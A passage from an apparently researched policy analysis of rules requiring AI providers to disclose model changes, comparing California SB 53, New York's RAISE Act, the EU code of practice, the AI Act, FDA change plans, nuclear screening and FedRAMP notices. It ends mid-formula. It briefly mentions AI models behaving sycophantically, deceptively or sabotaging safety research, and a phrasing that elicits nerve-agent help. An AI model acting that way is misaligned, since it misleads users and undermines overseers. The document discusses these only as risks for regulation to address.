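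xAI wrote its framework specifically for California. xAI (2025) declared on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, that the framework complied with the law, and xAI (2026) issued another version effective 30 June. Meta appears among the companies with published safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But such a policy can set limits on dangerous capabilities without telling a reader which updates call for a new transparency report.

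A test's legal force depends on which document contains it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their compliance frameworks, whereas Anthropic describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the voluntary policy contained a strict test and the compliance framework a loose one, the loose test would be the legal standard.

An early dispute suggests how hard vague wording would be to enforce. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. The group argued that the model had reached OpenAI's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Although that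 dispute was about safeguards, an outsider arguing that a company had missed a substantial modification would face the same problem, and would have no wording to cite if the company had published no test.

Developers can also change their tests. Google's framework has gone through four versions since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind. Under all three state laws, a large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A company could perhaps narrow its definition, release a model that the old definition would have covered, and publish the new definition weeks later. A court might well hold the company to the published version, but the statutes don't settle the point. A simple fix would be for a new definition to take effect only once the developer has published it.

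New York may eventually set a common test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator. California is less likely to set one soon, because "substantially modified" is not among the definitions its Department of Technology must review each year. The department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

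### The EU code: assess first, disclose later

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for risks on a very large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a provider can show that it meets these duties. Companies that sign the code promise to write a Model Report for each such model and give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Among other things, the report must justify why the provider considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and list conditions under which that justification would fail. The code covers only models; different rules govern changes to the AI systems that the Act calls high-risk.

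Measure 7.6 of the code deals with changes. A provider must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what it is able to act on) have changed or will change materially.
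- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

This trigger is usefully wider than the American one because its second example expressly includes extra tools and more computing power at the time of use, neither of which changes the model's weights. The trigger is also narrower, because the change must weaken the case that systemic risks are acceptable. A tool that loses its earlier reasoning can be very frustrating to use without making a catastrophe more likely.

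When a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the report, the provider must finish the updated report, and the full risk assessment behind it, before making the change available. When an incident or new evidence triggers the update, the provider should finish it within a reasonable time, and the model can stay on the market meanwhile.

The full assessment has four steps. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so assessing a modest change need not take as long as assessing a new model. The code sets no minimum time for the assessment and no waiting period after it, so a provider can release the change the same day it finishes.

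The code also requires providers to run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points they choose in advance, so that they notice when a change is serious enough to need a full assessment. OpenAI lists the release of an updated model as one possible trigger point. If a provider chooses its trigger points badly, it may release a change without the full assessment it should have had.

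Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office access to the report by the time a new model goes on the market. For an update, the provider has five business days after confirming the new version. The provider can delay delivery by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

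For example, suppose a provider confirmed its updated report on Monday 7 September 2026 and released the modified model that afternoon. The AI Office would have been entitled to see the report by 14 September. If the extra 15 days ran from that deadline, the full report could have arrived as late as 5 October, four weeks after the release. The Office would have had the interim report in the meantime, but the code does not require the interim report to arrive before the release either.

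The code therefore requires providers to assess a change before it takes effect but lets them disclose it afterwards. This still has some value, because they must do the assessment while they can still hold the change back, and the updated report must include a changelog with a version number, a date and reasons. But the Office can't object to a change it hasn't heard about. It also can't check that the assessment came first until it receives the report, and even then the provider entered the date itself.

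In some cases, the Office may learn more from disclosures required in California. A large developer that releases a substantially modified model there must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release, so a European official could read them online days before receiving the full Model Report. The code requires a published summary only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

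Small changes can add up even if none of them undermines the justification on its own. The code partly addresses this by requiring an updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. OpenAI's version of the first exemption requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model became more deceptive but no more capable, its provider could not use this exemption under the code, but might be able to under OpenAI's version.

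The code comes closer to requiring prior notice of safety frameworks than of changes to models. A signatory must confirm its overall safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and must give the Office access within five business days of confirming it. The Office should therefore have the framework about a week before the model is released. A drafter could provide similar notice of modifications by requiring signatories to confirm the updated report two weeks before release and keeping the five-day delivery limit.

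### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measures 7.6 and 7.7. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can enforce the Act but not the code. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and missing the five-day deadline would count mainly as evidence that the provider had not followed its chosen method. Of the three American laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026.

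### Urgent changes

None of the four has an explicit exception for urgent changes. New York's exceptions cover academic research at universities and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents allow for "exceptional circumstances", but Measures 7.6 and 7.7 do not. The 15-day delay is meant to make releases easier, so a provider could use it for an ordinary commercial launch.

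Suppose a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets its model to give real help with making a nerve agent. If the developer blocks the phrasing with a filter, it has probably not modified the model for the purposes of the American laws and can act at once. Going back to an earlier version that already has its own report should be equally simple. Retraining is harder because, if the retrained model counts as substantially modified, the developer must publish a report by the time it deploys the model, however urgent the fix is.

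A developer can lighten this burden because its framework, rather than the law, determines how thorough the underlying assessment must be. The framework could provide for a shorter assessment in emergencies. The laws also let the developer redact the phrasing to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but they don't let it postpone the report.

Under the EU code, the discovery undermines the justification and the repair helps to restore it, so the provider could reasonably release the repair first and update the report within a reasonable time. This depends on the repair only reducing risk, and providers can be wrong about that. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers exposed a worse fault while fixing a precision problem. If a provider expects the retrained model to be materially more capable as well as safer, and the added capability undermines the justification, it must complete the full assessment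 before release, however urgent the repair.

The table sets out the four sets of rules, with the code's two routes on separate lines.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Urgent exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Substantially modified frontier model; large developers describe their own test | Report before or at release | The public | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with the test described "in detail" | Report before or at release | The public | None |
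| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Report before or at release | The public | None |
| EU code, deliberate change | Change that materially undermines the justification for accepting systemic risk | Assessment and updated report finished before release; delivery within 5 business days of confirmation, with a possible delay of up to 15 more | AI Office | None |
| EU code, incident or new evidence | Event that materially undermines the same justification | Update within a reasonable time; same delivery limits | AI Office | None, but the model can stay on the market during the update |

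## Deciding which changes must be disclosed first

Three American states let developers decide which modifications are substantial, and the EU code addresses only systemic risk. A drafter who wants the rule itself to determine which changes need prior notice needs a trigger, a test that an engineer can apply before releasing a change. The trigger can depend on which component changes, how large the technical change is, how much the system's behaviour changes, or whether the change weakens an earlier safety case.

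### Four possible triggers

A list of components is the easiest trigger to apply, because an engineer only has to know which part of the system is about to change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, suggests sorting changes by layer: the model, the system around it (including tools and system prompts), the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. It also suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't count. EU guidance on medical software already does this. In July 2026 the Commission also issued guidance on substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for digital products. That guidance has 67 practical examples in all, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

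A list of components whose changes must be disclosed doesn't separate a corrected typo in a system prompt from the Grok edit of May 2025, because both change the same component. It also misses changes its drafters didn't foresee. Few would have thought to list load balancing, which spread Anthropic's misrouting to many more users in August 2025. Providers can also often get the same effect in more than one way. If the list covered only weights, a company could make its model terser by editing the prompt, without disclosing the change first.

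The size of a technical change is also fairly easy to check, since companies keep records of their training runs. The Commission uses size to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under its guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains.

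That threshold determines who is responsible, and it would make a poor trigger for disclosure. OpenAI's sycophantic update almost certainly used far less than a third of the computing power of GPT-4o's original training, and editing a prompt requires no training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model, from prompts and settings at the low end to distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, at the high end. But they also cite an experiment in which adding redundant wording to prompts made the output much worse. They propose combining a computing threshold with a search for new or greater risks.

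A provider can decide whether to give notice by measuring behaviour rather than guessing from the size of the change. It runs the same tests on the old and new versions and gives notice if any result moves by more than a set amount. This catches harmful changes whatever their cause, without requiring notice of harmless ones, but only if the tests measure the affected behaviour. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its update would probably not have triggered notice. Running a full set of tests before every small edit is also expensive.

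The remaining option is to ask whether the change weakens the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, a change to that filter matters even if hardly any users would notice it. This test focuses on serious harm. But it requires a safety case and someone competent to judge how the change affects it, and it doesn't cover problems that the safety case left out. Most of the faults that annoyed Claude Code users in 2026 would not have triggered disclosure under this test.

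A drafter can combine these approaches by using a broad list of components to determine which changes the provider must log and test, then using the test results and the safety case to determine which of those changes need notice. A few kinds of change should need notice regardless of the test results, because tests are bad at detecting them.

### The EU test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has a more developed test for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider does this assessment itself for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

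Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its current user just continues to use it. According to EU product guidance that CERRE cites, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. Neither Article 3(23) nor Article 43(4) sets a notice period.

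The definition depends on whether compliance "is affected", which nobody can know for certain before making the change. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the definition but is not binding, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A disclosure rule should follow the recital's wording, because the rule is meant to make providers act before they know the result.

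The exemption for foreseen changes is important for systems that continue to learn in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider documents that a recruiting tool will adjust its rankings every month, and that its accuracy for each demographic group will stay within two points of the assessed level. A one-point shift in accuracy is then a planned change, but a five-point shift is not and may be substantial.

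This spares providers from reassessing routine updates, but they write the plans themselves. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. No outside body has to approve the plan for most listed uses, so a provider could describe future changes loosely enough that almost nothing would count as unforeseen.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the EU's high-risk requirements without changing the test. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

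Systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recital to the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The provider of an older system has a strong reason to call every update insignificant, because admitting to one significant change would subject the system to all the high-risk duties.

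### A recruiting tool and a hospital

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

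Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could make it slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. It might also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Different people would then get interviews, even though nobody had changed the code or training data.

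Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. CERRE says that whether this change is substantial depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it or the exemption for continuous learning applies. That is a fair reading of the Act, but a poor basis for deciding who gets notice, because the vendor could anticipate future upgrades in one sentence, years before the new model exists. The retailer would still need to know about the swap, since the new model might rank the same applicants differently. A disclosure rule can require the vendor to tell the customer even when the first assessment exempts it from a second one.

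The settings page creates a different problem because the retailer, not the vendor, makes that change. Under the AI Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, now lists the help the original provider owes such a customer, including technical documentation and information about known failure modes. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification. A vendor investigating complaints might therefore not know that its tool is running with different settings.

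CERRE's other main example is a hospital that has connected four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards for deterioration. Both use A's risk rating. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had described this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the update may make C worse. C sets tight alarm thresholds for patients A rates high-risk and looser ones for patients A rates low-risk, to spare staff from too many alarms. Suppose A used to rate 30 in every 100 elderly patients high-risk and now rates 20 high-risk. The ten reclassified as low-risk now get the looser thresholds, which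 C's vendor tested only on patients the old version of A had rated low-risk. If the ten are sicker on average than those patients, C may raise the alarm too late for some of the ten.

All four vendors could truthfully say they had not substantially modified anything. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would treat connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, partly to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. But the guidelines cover whether the combination is high-risk, not who must report a change inside it. A disclosure rule could require A's vendor to tell the hospital about every recalibration, including planned ones. The hospital knows what it has connected to A, even if the vendor doesn't know that C exists.

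Most general-purpose chatbots have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. A disclosure rule can create one by requiring the provider to file a description and test results for the version running when the rule takes effect.

### Changes that a regulator accepts in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also exempts planned changes, but it reviews the plan first. The maker of an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its marketing application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new marketing application for each one.

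For example, the plan for a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a set test and does no worse than the old one for any group of patients. The maker can release a version that finds 96% and meets the other condition, but the plan doesn't cover one that finds 93%. The plan also can't allow the maker to add tumour detection, because that would change what the device is for.

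The FDA expects a predetermined change control plan to cover a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can test. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024, and Ropes & Gray described the modifications as "pre-authorized" in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The agency issued a new final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), this version also covers labelling and quality controls, and has a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

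Under a disclosure rule, such a plan serves as advance notice. Recipients learn what may change and within what limits, and for most individual changes, the provider then only has to log them. This suits regular retraining but works less well for a chatbot's system prompt, because nobody can list next month's edits in advance. The hospital example also suggests that providers should tell customers who feed a system's output into something else about each planned change when it happens.

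### The nuclear screening test

Nuclear regulators face a similar sorting problem. Reactor operators constantly change equipment and procedures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not sensibly approve every change. Since the 1960s, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, has let operators make some changes without prior approval.

The operator compares each proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains why it is safe. If the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, the operator needs a licence amendment. For other changes, the operator must get an amendment before going ahead if the change meets any of the eight criteria in the regulation.

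Four of the criteria apply to changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or malfunction that the report already covers. Two apply to changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. Another applies to changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last applies to changes that depart from the calculation methods used in the report.

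If a change meets none of the criteria, the operator may make it without asking the regulator first. The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change didn't need an amendment, and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. FedRAMP, the American programme that vets cloud services for government use, also sorts changes into classes with different duties.

Most of the nuclear criteria are easy to adapt to AI. A provider could ask whether an update makes a known failure more likely, or makes possible a failure that the safety case does not cover. The criterion about methods is particularly useful because if a provider replaces a hard safety test with an easier one, its model may appear to have improved when only the test has changed. Under a similar rule for AI, the provider would have to give notice of a new test even if nothing else had changed.

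The comparison doesn't extend to prediction. If a new cooling pump starts a few seconds more slowly than the old one, engineers can calculate how the delay would affect an accident, but nobody could have calculated how a reward based on thumbs-up clicks would affect GPT-4o. AI providers therefore have to rely much more on measurement, which requires the right tests.

### Small changes that add up

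Under any disclosure threshold, changes too small to require notice can add up to a large one. Suppose a provider must give notice before any update that moves its chatbot's refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests it refuses, by three percentage points or more. The last disclosed version refuses 94% of these requests. The provider then releases six updates that each lower the rate by 0.8 points. None of them requires notice, but together they lower the rate to 89.2%.

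| Update | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from last disclosed version | Notice needed under the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| 2 | 92.4% | −0.8 | −1.6 | No |
| 3 | 91.6% | −0.8 | −2.4 | No |
| 4 | 90.8% | −0.8 | −3.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 90.0% | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| 6 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.6 | No |

If the provider compares each update only with the one before, it never has to give notice, even though the refusal rate falls by 4.8 points in total. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the chatbot used to answer 600 and now answers 1,080, an increase of 80%. If the provider instead compares each update with the last disclosed version, the fourth update exceeds the disclosure threshold, and the provider must disclose it before release. That version then becomes the new baseline.

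CERRE suggests a looser remedy, a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but presents it only as a possible backstop and warns about the extra burden. CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, as a rule. Its paper received support or input from companies that would benefit from this exemption, including Apple and Microsoft, though the worry about discouraging improvements is reasonable. If the provider in the example released one update a month, a check every six months would catch the decline only after the sixth update. Comparing each update with the last disclosed version would catch it before the fourth.

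Resetting the baseline lets a chatbot keep getting worse as long as its provider keeps giving notice. After twelve such updates, the refusal rate would be 9.6 points lower, but each of the three notices would have reported a fall of only 3.2 points. So each notice should also give the total change since the first version the provider disclosed.

Comparing each update only with the last disclosed version can also miss large changes when results move in both directions. If one update raises the refusal rate to 2.9 points above the baseline and the next lowers it to 2.9 points below, neither is three points away from the last disclosed version, yet users see a drop of 5.8 points between the two updates. The rule should therefore compare each update with both the last disclosed version and the version immediately before it, and require notice if either difference crosses the threshold.

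Random variation makes small changes hard to measure. If a provider tests each version on a separate sample of 1,000 harmful requests, the results for two equally cautious versions will differ by more than a point about a third of the time. In the example, the fourth update would appear to fall below the three-point trigger in about four tests out of ten, and a provider could repeat the test until it got that result. The rule can limit this by fixing the number of test requests in advance and requiring the provider to report every run.

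The provider must also keep the last disclosed version working so that it can run the same test on both versions. Hacker and Holweg similarly recommend keeping the original version of a customised model because it helps investigators work out whether a harmful answer came from the original or from the customisation.

Even a good measure of refusals won't show that a chatbot has become more flattering or worse at arithmetic. A provider can track several measures, but six updates might each change something different without moving any measure very far. A disclosure rule could therefore require a full comparison after a certain time or number of updates, whatever the tests show. The EU code uses a time limit for systemic risk, with reports every six months for the most capable models.

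### Changes labelled minor

A provider can also avoid giving notice by describing a change as smaller than it is. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 proves that an AI company did this deliberately, but a company could describe a change by its aim, as a "performance improvement", without mentioning the side effects. It could also split one large change into several small ones, or call the change a test. CERRE notes that a provider's A/B test on a live system might count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment could trigger the EU's rules.

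Under the nuclear rule, much can depend on how a company classifies its own change. Southern California Edison installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after concluding under 10 CFR 50.59 that the redesign itself didn't need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The plant never restarted, and Edison retired it in 2013. Critics said the company should have asked for approval first, but a review might not have found the fault, which came from vibrations that the designers' computer models had failed to predict.

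Companies are more tempted to mislabel a change when the label lets them avoid more work or delay. Avoiding a new conformity assessment may save months of work, while avoiding a notice saves little unless the notice comes with a long wait. A rule that requires only notice should therefore lead to less mislabelling than one that requires approval.

It also helps to require a written reason for the classification before the change goes out, as the nuclear rule does. If the log includes minor changes and their test results, a regulator can check a random sample. The rule can also treat changes made for the same purpose within, say, 30 days as a single change, to discourage splitting a major change into minor ones.

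A provider may misclassify a change by honest mistake, for example by assuming that a load-balancing change is harmless. When it learns of the mistake, it should have to send the missing notice promptly, but it should face a penalty only if the original classification was unreasonable. If every mistake brought a fine, providers would protect themselves by giving notice of every change.

### Five changes classified

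Suppose a rule requires providers to log every change before it takes effect, and to give prior notice of any change that crosses a behavioural trigger or may weaken the safety case. Three kinds of change would need notice even if they met neither test, unless an accepted plan covered them: new weights, new defaults that the provider knows will reduce quality, and new restrictions that users can't see. The table applies each test to five common changes, leaving aside urgent cases.

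| Change | Size of technical change | Measured behaviour | Safety case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tune | Usually small next to the original training | Hard to predict | May weaken | Prior notice |
| One-line prompt edit | Tiny | Anything from no effect to a severe one | Depends on the line | Log first; prior notice if it changes what the system will say or do |
| Lower default effort | None | Often slightly worse | Usually unaffected | Prior notice |
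| New hidden filter | Small | Averages barely move | May even improve | Prior notice and a label on affected answers |
| Rollback | None | Same as an earlier version | Usually assessed already | Log first; notify at the same time |

A new fine-tune needs advance notice because its side effects are hard to foresee, as with the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Regular retraining within an accepted plan needs only a log entry and a message to customers who feed the model's output into other systems.

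The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. Correcting a spelling mistake needs only a log entry and a quick test. But if a new line tells a tenants' chatbot to stop quoting legal limits on deposits, the provider should give notice even if every general test result stays the same, because the line changes the advice people get. Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's answers also calls for notice.

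Lowering a model's default effort setting does not change its weights and probably does not affect the safety case, so rules about catastrophic risk would not cover it. But the provider knows beforehand that it is trading some quality for speed or lower cost. Notice is easy to give in this case, and it gives customers time to choose the higher setting themselves.

Average test results are almost useless for detecting a hidden filter, because it may affect very few requests. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would have affected about three requests in a typical sample of 10,000. The rule therefore has to cover hidden filters explicitly and require a label on each affected answer, which Fable 5's users did not have.

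Rollbacks need a special provision. If a provider wants to withdraw a faulty version it has disclosed, the older version may differ from it by far more than three points, so the behavioural trigger would require notice before the repair. The rule should let a provider return to any previously disclosed version as soon as it logs the change, provided it also restores the prompts, filters and tools that surrounded the model. Otherwise the old model will run in a combination that nobody has tested. An old version may also contain a security hole that a later update closed, and a provider that knows of one should have to give notice before restoring that version.

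## Setting the notice period, the recipients and the contents

A rule that sorts changes into classes must also set how long changes in each class wait before taking effect, who receives the notice and what it contains. The American FedRAMP programme sets out these requirements in detail for cloud services. Its current rules, dated 24 June 2026, rely on notice where the old ones required permission.

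Under the old process, a provider needed government approval before making a significant change. A critic quoted by FedRAMP (2025) said approval often took 4 to 12 months. When FedRAMP proposed a replacement in April 2025, it called the old process a "devastating bottleneck". The draft still required an independent assessor to agree before any major change. The provider also had to discuss the change with agencies at two monthly meetings in a row and give two weeks' notice of the first, which meant a wait of about six weeks. The final rules also require a six-week wait for major changes, but the assessor can no longer block them.

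### FedRAMP's classes and deadlines

The rules cover only significant changes, which FedRAMP (2026) defines as those likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider first asks whether the change would alter the certification level of the whole service. If it would, notice is not enough and the service needs a new assessment. If it wouldn't, the provider asks whether the change is routine and regularly recurring, then whether it is transformative, meaning that it brings substantial new security risks that need in-depth assessment. Any other significant change is adaptive.

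| Class | Notice before the change | Notice after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | None |
| Adaptive | None | Within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting; final plans at least 10 business days before | Within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 business days of completing verification |

After a transformative change, the provider also has 30 business days to update its user guides.

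Prior notice therefore applies to very few changes. According to FedRAMP, a small service may go years without a transformative change, while the largest providers may make several a year. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP expected the vast majority of significant changes to be adaptive, and made the provider solely responsible for choosing the class. Because of the order of the questions, a provider who isn't sure a change is transformative can also treat it as adaptive and announce it afterwards. In its stricter April 2025 draft, FedRAMP told providers to use the most serious class likely to apply. An AI rule should keep that instruction, because AI providers have often underestimated their own changes.

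In FedRAMP's two AI examples, the class of a change depends on what happens to federal data. Adding models to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose the data to new services. A new AI feature is transformative if it affects the data differently from existing features, for instance by training on it. But an agency that uses a model to draft replies to benefit claimants would care at least as much about whether the replies change. A provider could argue that swapping one model for another is a like-for-like replacement, which FedRAMP classes as adaptive, and tell the agency two weeks after the swap. Lowering the default reasoning effort could pass as "tuning performance configurations", one of FedRAMP's examples of a routine change, and need no notice. A drafter can borrow the classes and deadlines but needs a trigger based on changes in the system's behaviour.

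Providers must keep auditable records of how they evaluated each potentially significant change and show them to FedRAMP on request, so FedRAMP can check how they classified it. Under a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can also make a provider wait longer before making changes or get approval in advance. This is a sensible use of approval, because most providers still need only give notice, while one that abuses the system can lose that freedom.

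In an emergency or incident, FedRAMP lets a provider make any significant change, even a transformative one, without following the notice rules in advance. The provider must still follow all relevant procedures, notify everyone who would normally receive notice, supply all the usual notification materials retroactively and complete an appropriate assessment after the incident. The clause sets no deadline of its own for these steps. It waives only the duties that come before the change, so the usual deadlines of five or ten business days after finishing arguably still apply, but FedRAMP doesn't say so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that the same rules set a much shorter limit for some security incidents, which providers must report within 15 minutes.

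The rules are too new for there to be much evidence of their results. They have applied to services seeking FedRAMP's newer type of certification since 4 July 2026, but services with existing certifications don't have to follow them until 1 January 2027.

### What a notice contains

A FedRAMP notice must include at least these ten items:

1. The service's FedRAMP ID
2. The assessor's name, if there is one
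3. Any related vulnerability
4. The type of change, and why the provider chose that type
5. A short description of the change
6. The reason for it
7. A summary of its impact on customers, including anything they must now configure themselves
8. The plan and timeline, including how the provider will check the affected security controls
9. A copy of the business or security impact analysis
10. The name and title of the person who approved it

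Most of these items carry over to AI, but an AI notice needs more detail. Customers need to know which model identifier, setting or prompt text is changing, when the first user outside testing will get the new version, and when the later stages of the rollout will follow. They also need results from the same tests on the old and new versions. FedRAMP's April 2025 draft also listed a rollback plan, instructions for opting in to optional changes and an account of the risk to agencies that didn't opt in. The final list omits all three, but an AI rule should restore them and add any doubts that testers raised and the provider did not resolve. If OpenAI had had to fill in a form with a space for such doubts in April 2025, it would have either reported its testers' unease about GPT-4o or knowingly left it out.

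A notice can contain all of this and still be short. The company behind the tenants' chatbot might write: "From 10.00 on Tuesday 12 January 2027, the assistant will stop quoting legal limits on deposits and will refer tenants to their local council. It gave the wrong limit in 14 of 200 tests. The first stage covers 5% of users, and everyone will have the new version by Friday. Business customers can keep the current version until 12 February." The test report, the full prompt text and the approver's name can go in an attachment.

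FedRAMP requires notices in both human-readable form and JSON, a format that software can process. A customer's software could then start the customer's own tests automatically when a notice arrives. Providers can choose how to deliver notices. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier version of the rules, most providers in the trial phase sent an email and uploaded a copy to a secure site.

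Providers must also keep the last 12 months of notices available. That period is short for AI because small changes can take more than a year to add up to a large one, and a customer who wants to compare today's system with the one it bought in 2025 needs every notice in between.

### What recipients can do with the time

A notice period is useful only if a recipient can test the new version, switch to another one, prepare its staff or object before the period ends.

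With zero notice, the provider sends the message when it makes the change. Nobody can prepare, but a customer whose application fails the next morning knows to check whether the change caused it. FedRAMP's rule for adaptive changes doesn't guarantee even this, since the explanation may arrive two weeks after the fault.

A few days' notice is enough for a customer with automated tests to check a change, provided it can run them on the new version. Without early access, the customer can only guess at the effects from the provider's description. The notice period should therefore start when customers can use the new version, and it should run in business days, so that a provider can't announce a change on Friday night and make it on Monday morning. A few days also gives customers time to pin their applications to a named snapshot, but it is too short for a hospital to retrain its nurses.

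With several weeks' notice, customers can rewrite prompts, retrain staff or find another supplier, and outside evaluators can run a serious study. Under FedRAMP, agencies get initial plans six weeks before a transformative change so that they can start budgeting and scheduling. These plans may still change, but agencies get final plans that they can rely on two weeks before the change.

Six weeks is long compared with the time between some AI updates, though. OpenAI's October and November 2026 changes to its "chat-latest" alias came less than seven weeks apart. Under a 30-business-day rule, OpenAI would have had to announce the November model within a week of the October one taking effect, so customers would have been preparing for the next version while still getting used to the current one.

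Providers can often avoid a long wait by keeping the old version running after they release the new one. A customer who can stay on the old version for two months gets two months to test, and people who want the new version can have it at once. FedRAMP's April 2025 draft similarly told providers to opt agencies out of transformative changes automatically, where possible, and let them opt in when ready. Running two versions costs the provider money, and it doesn't work for changes that affect everyone at once, such as those to a shared safety filter. Where it is possible, the notice period before the provider withdraws the old version matters most.

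### A test for how long to wait

The following test is the author's illustration, and no law or study uses it. Waiting d days is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c × d

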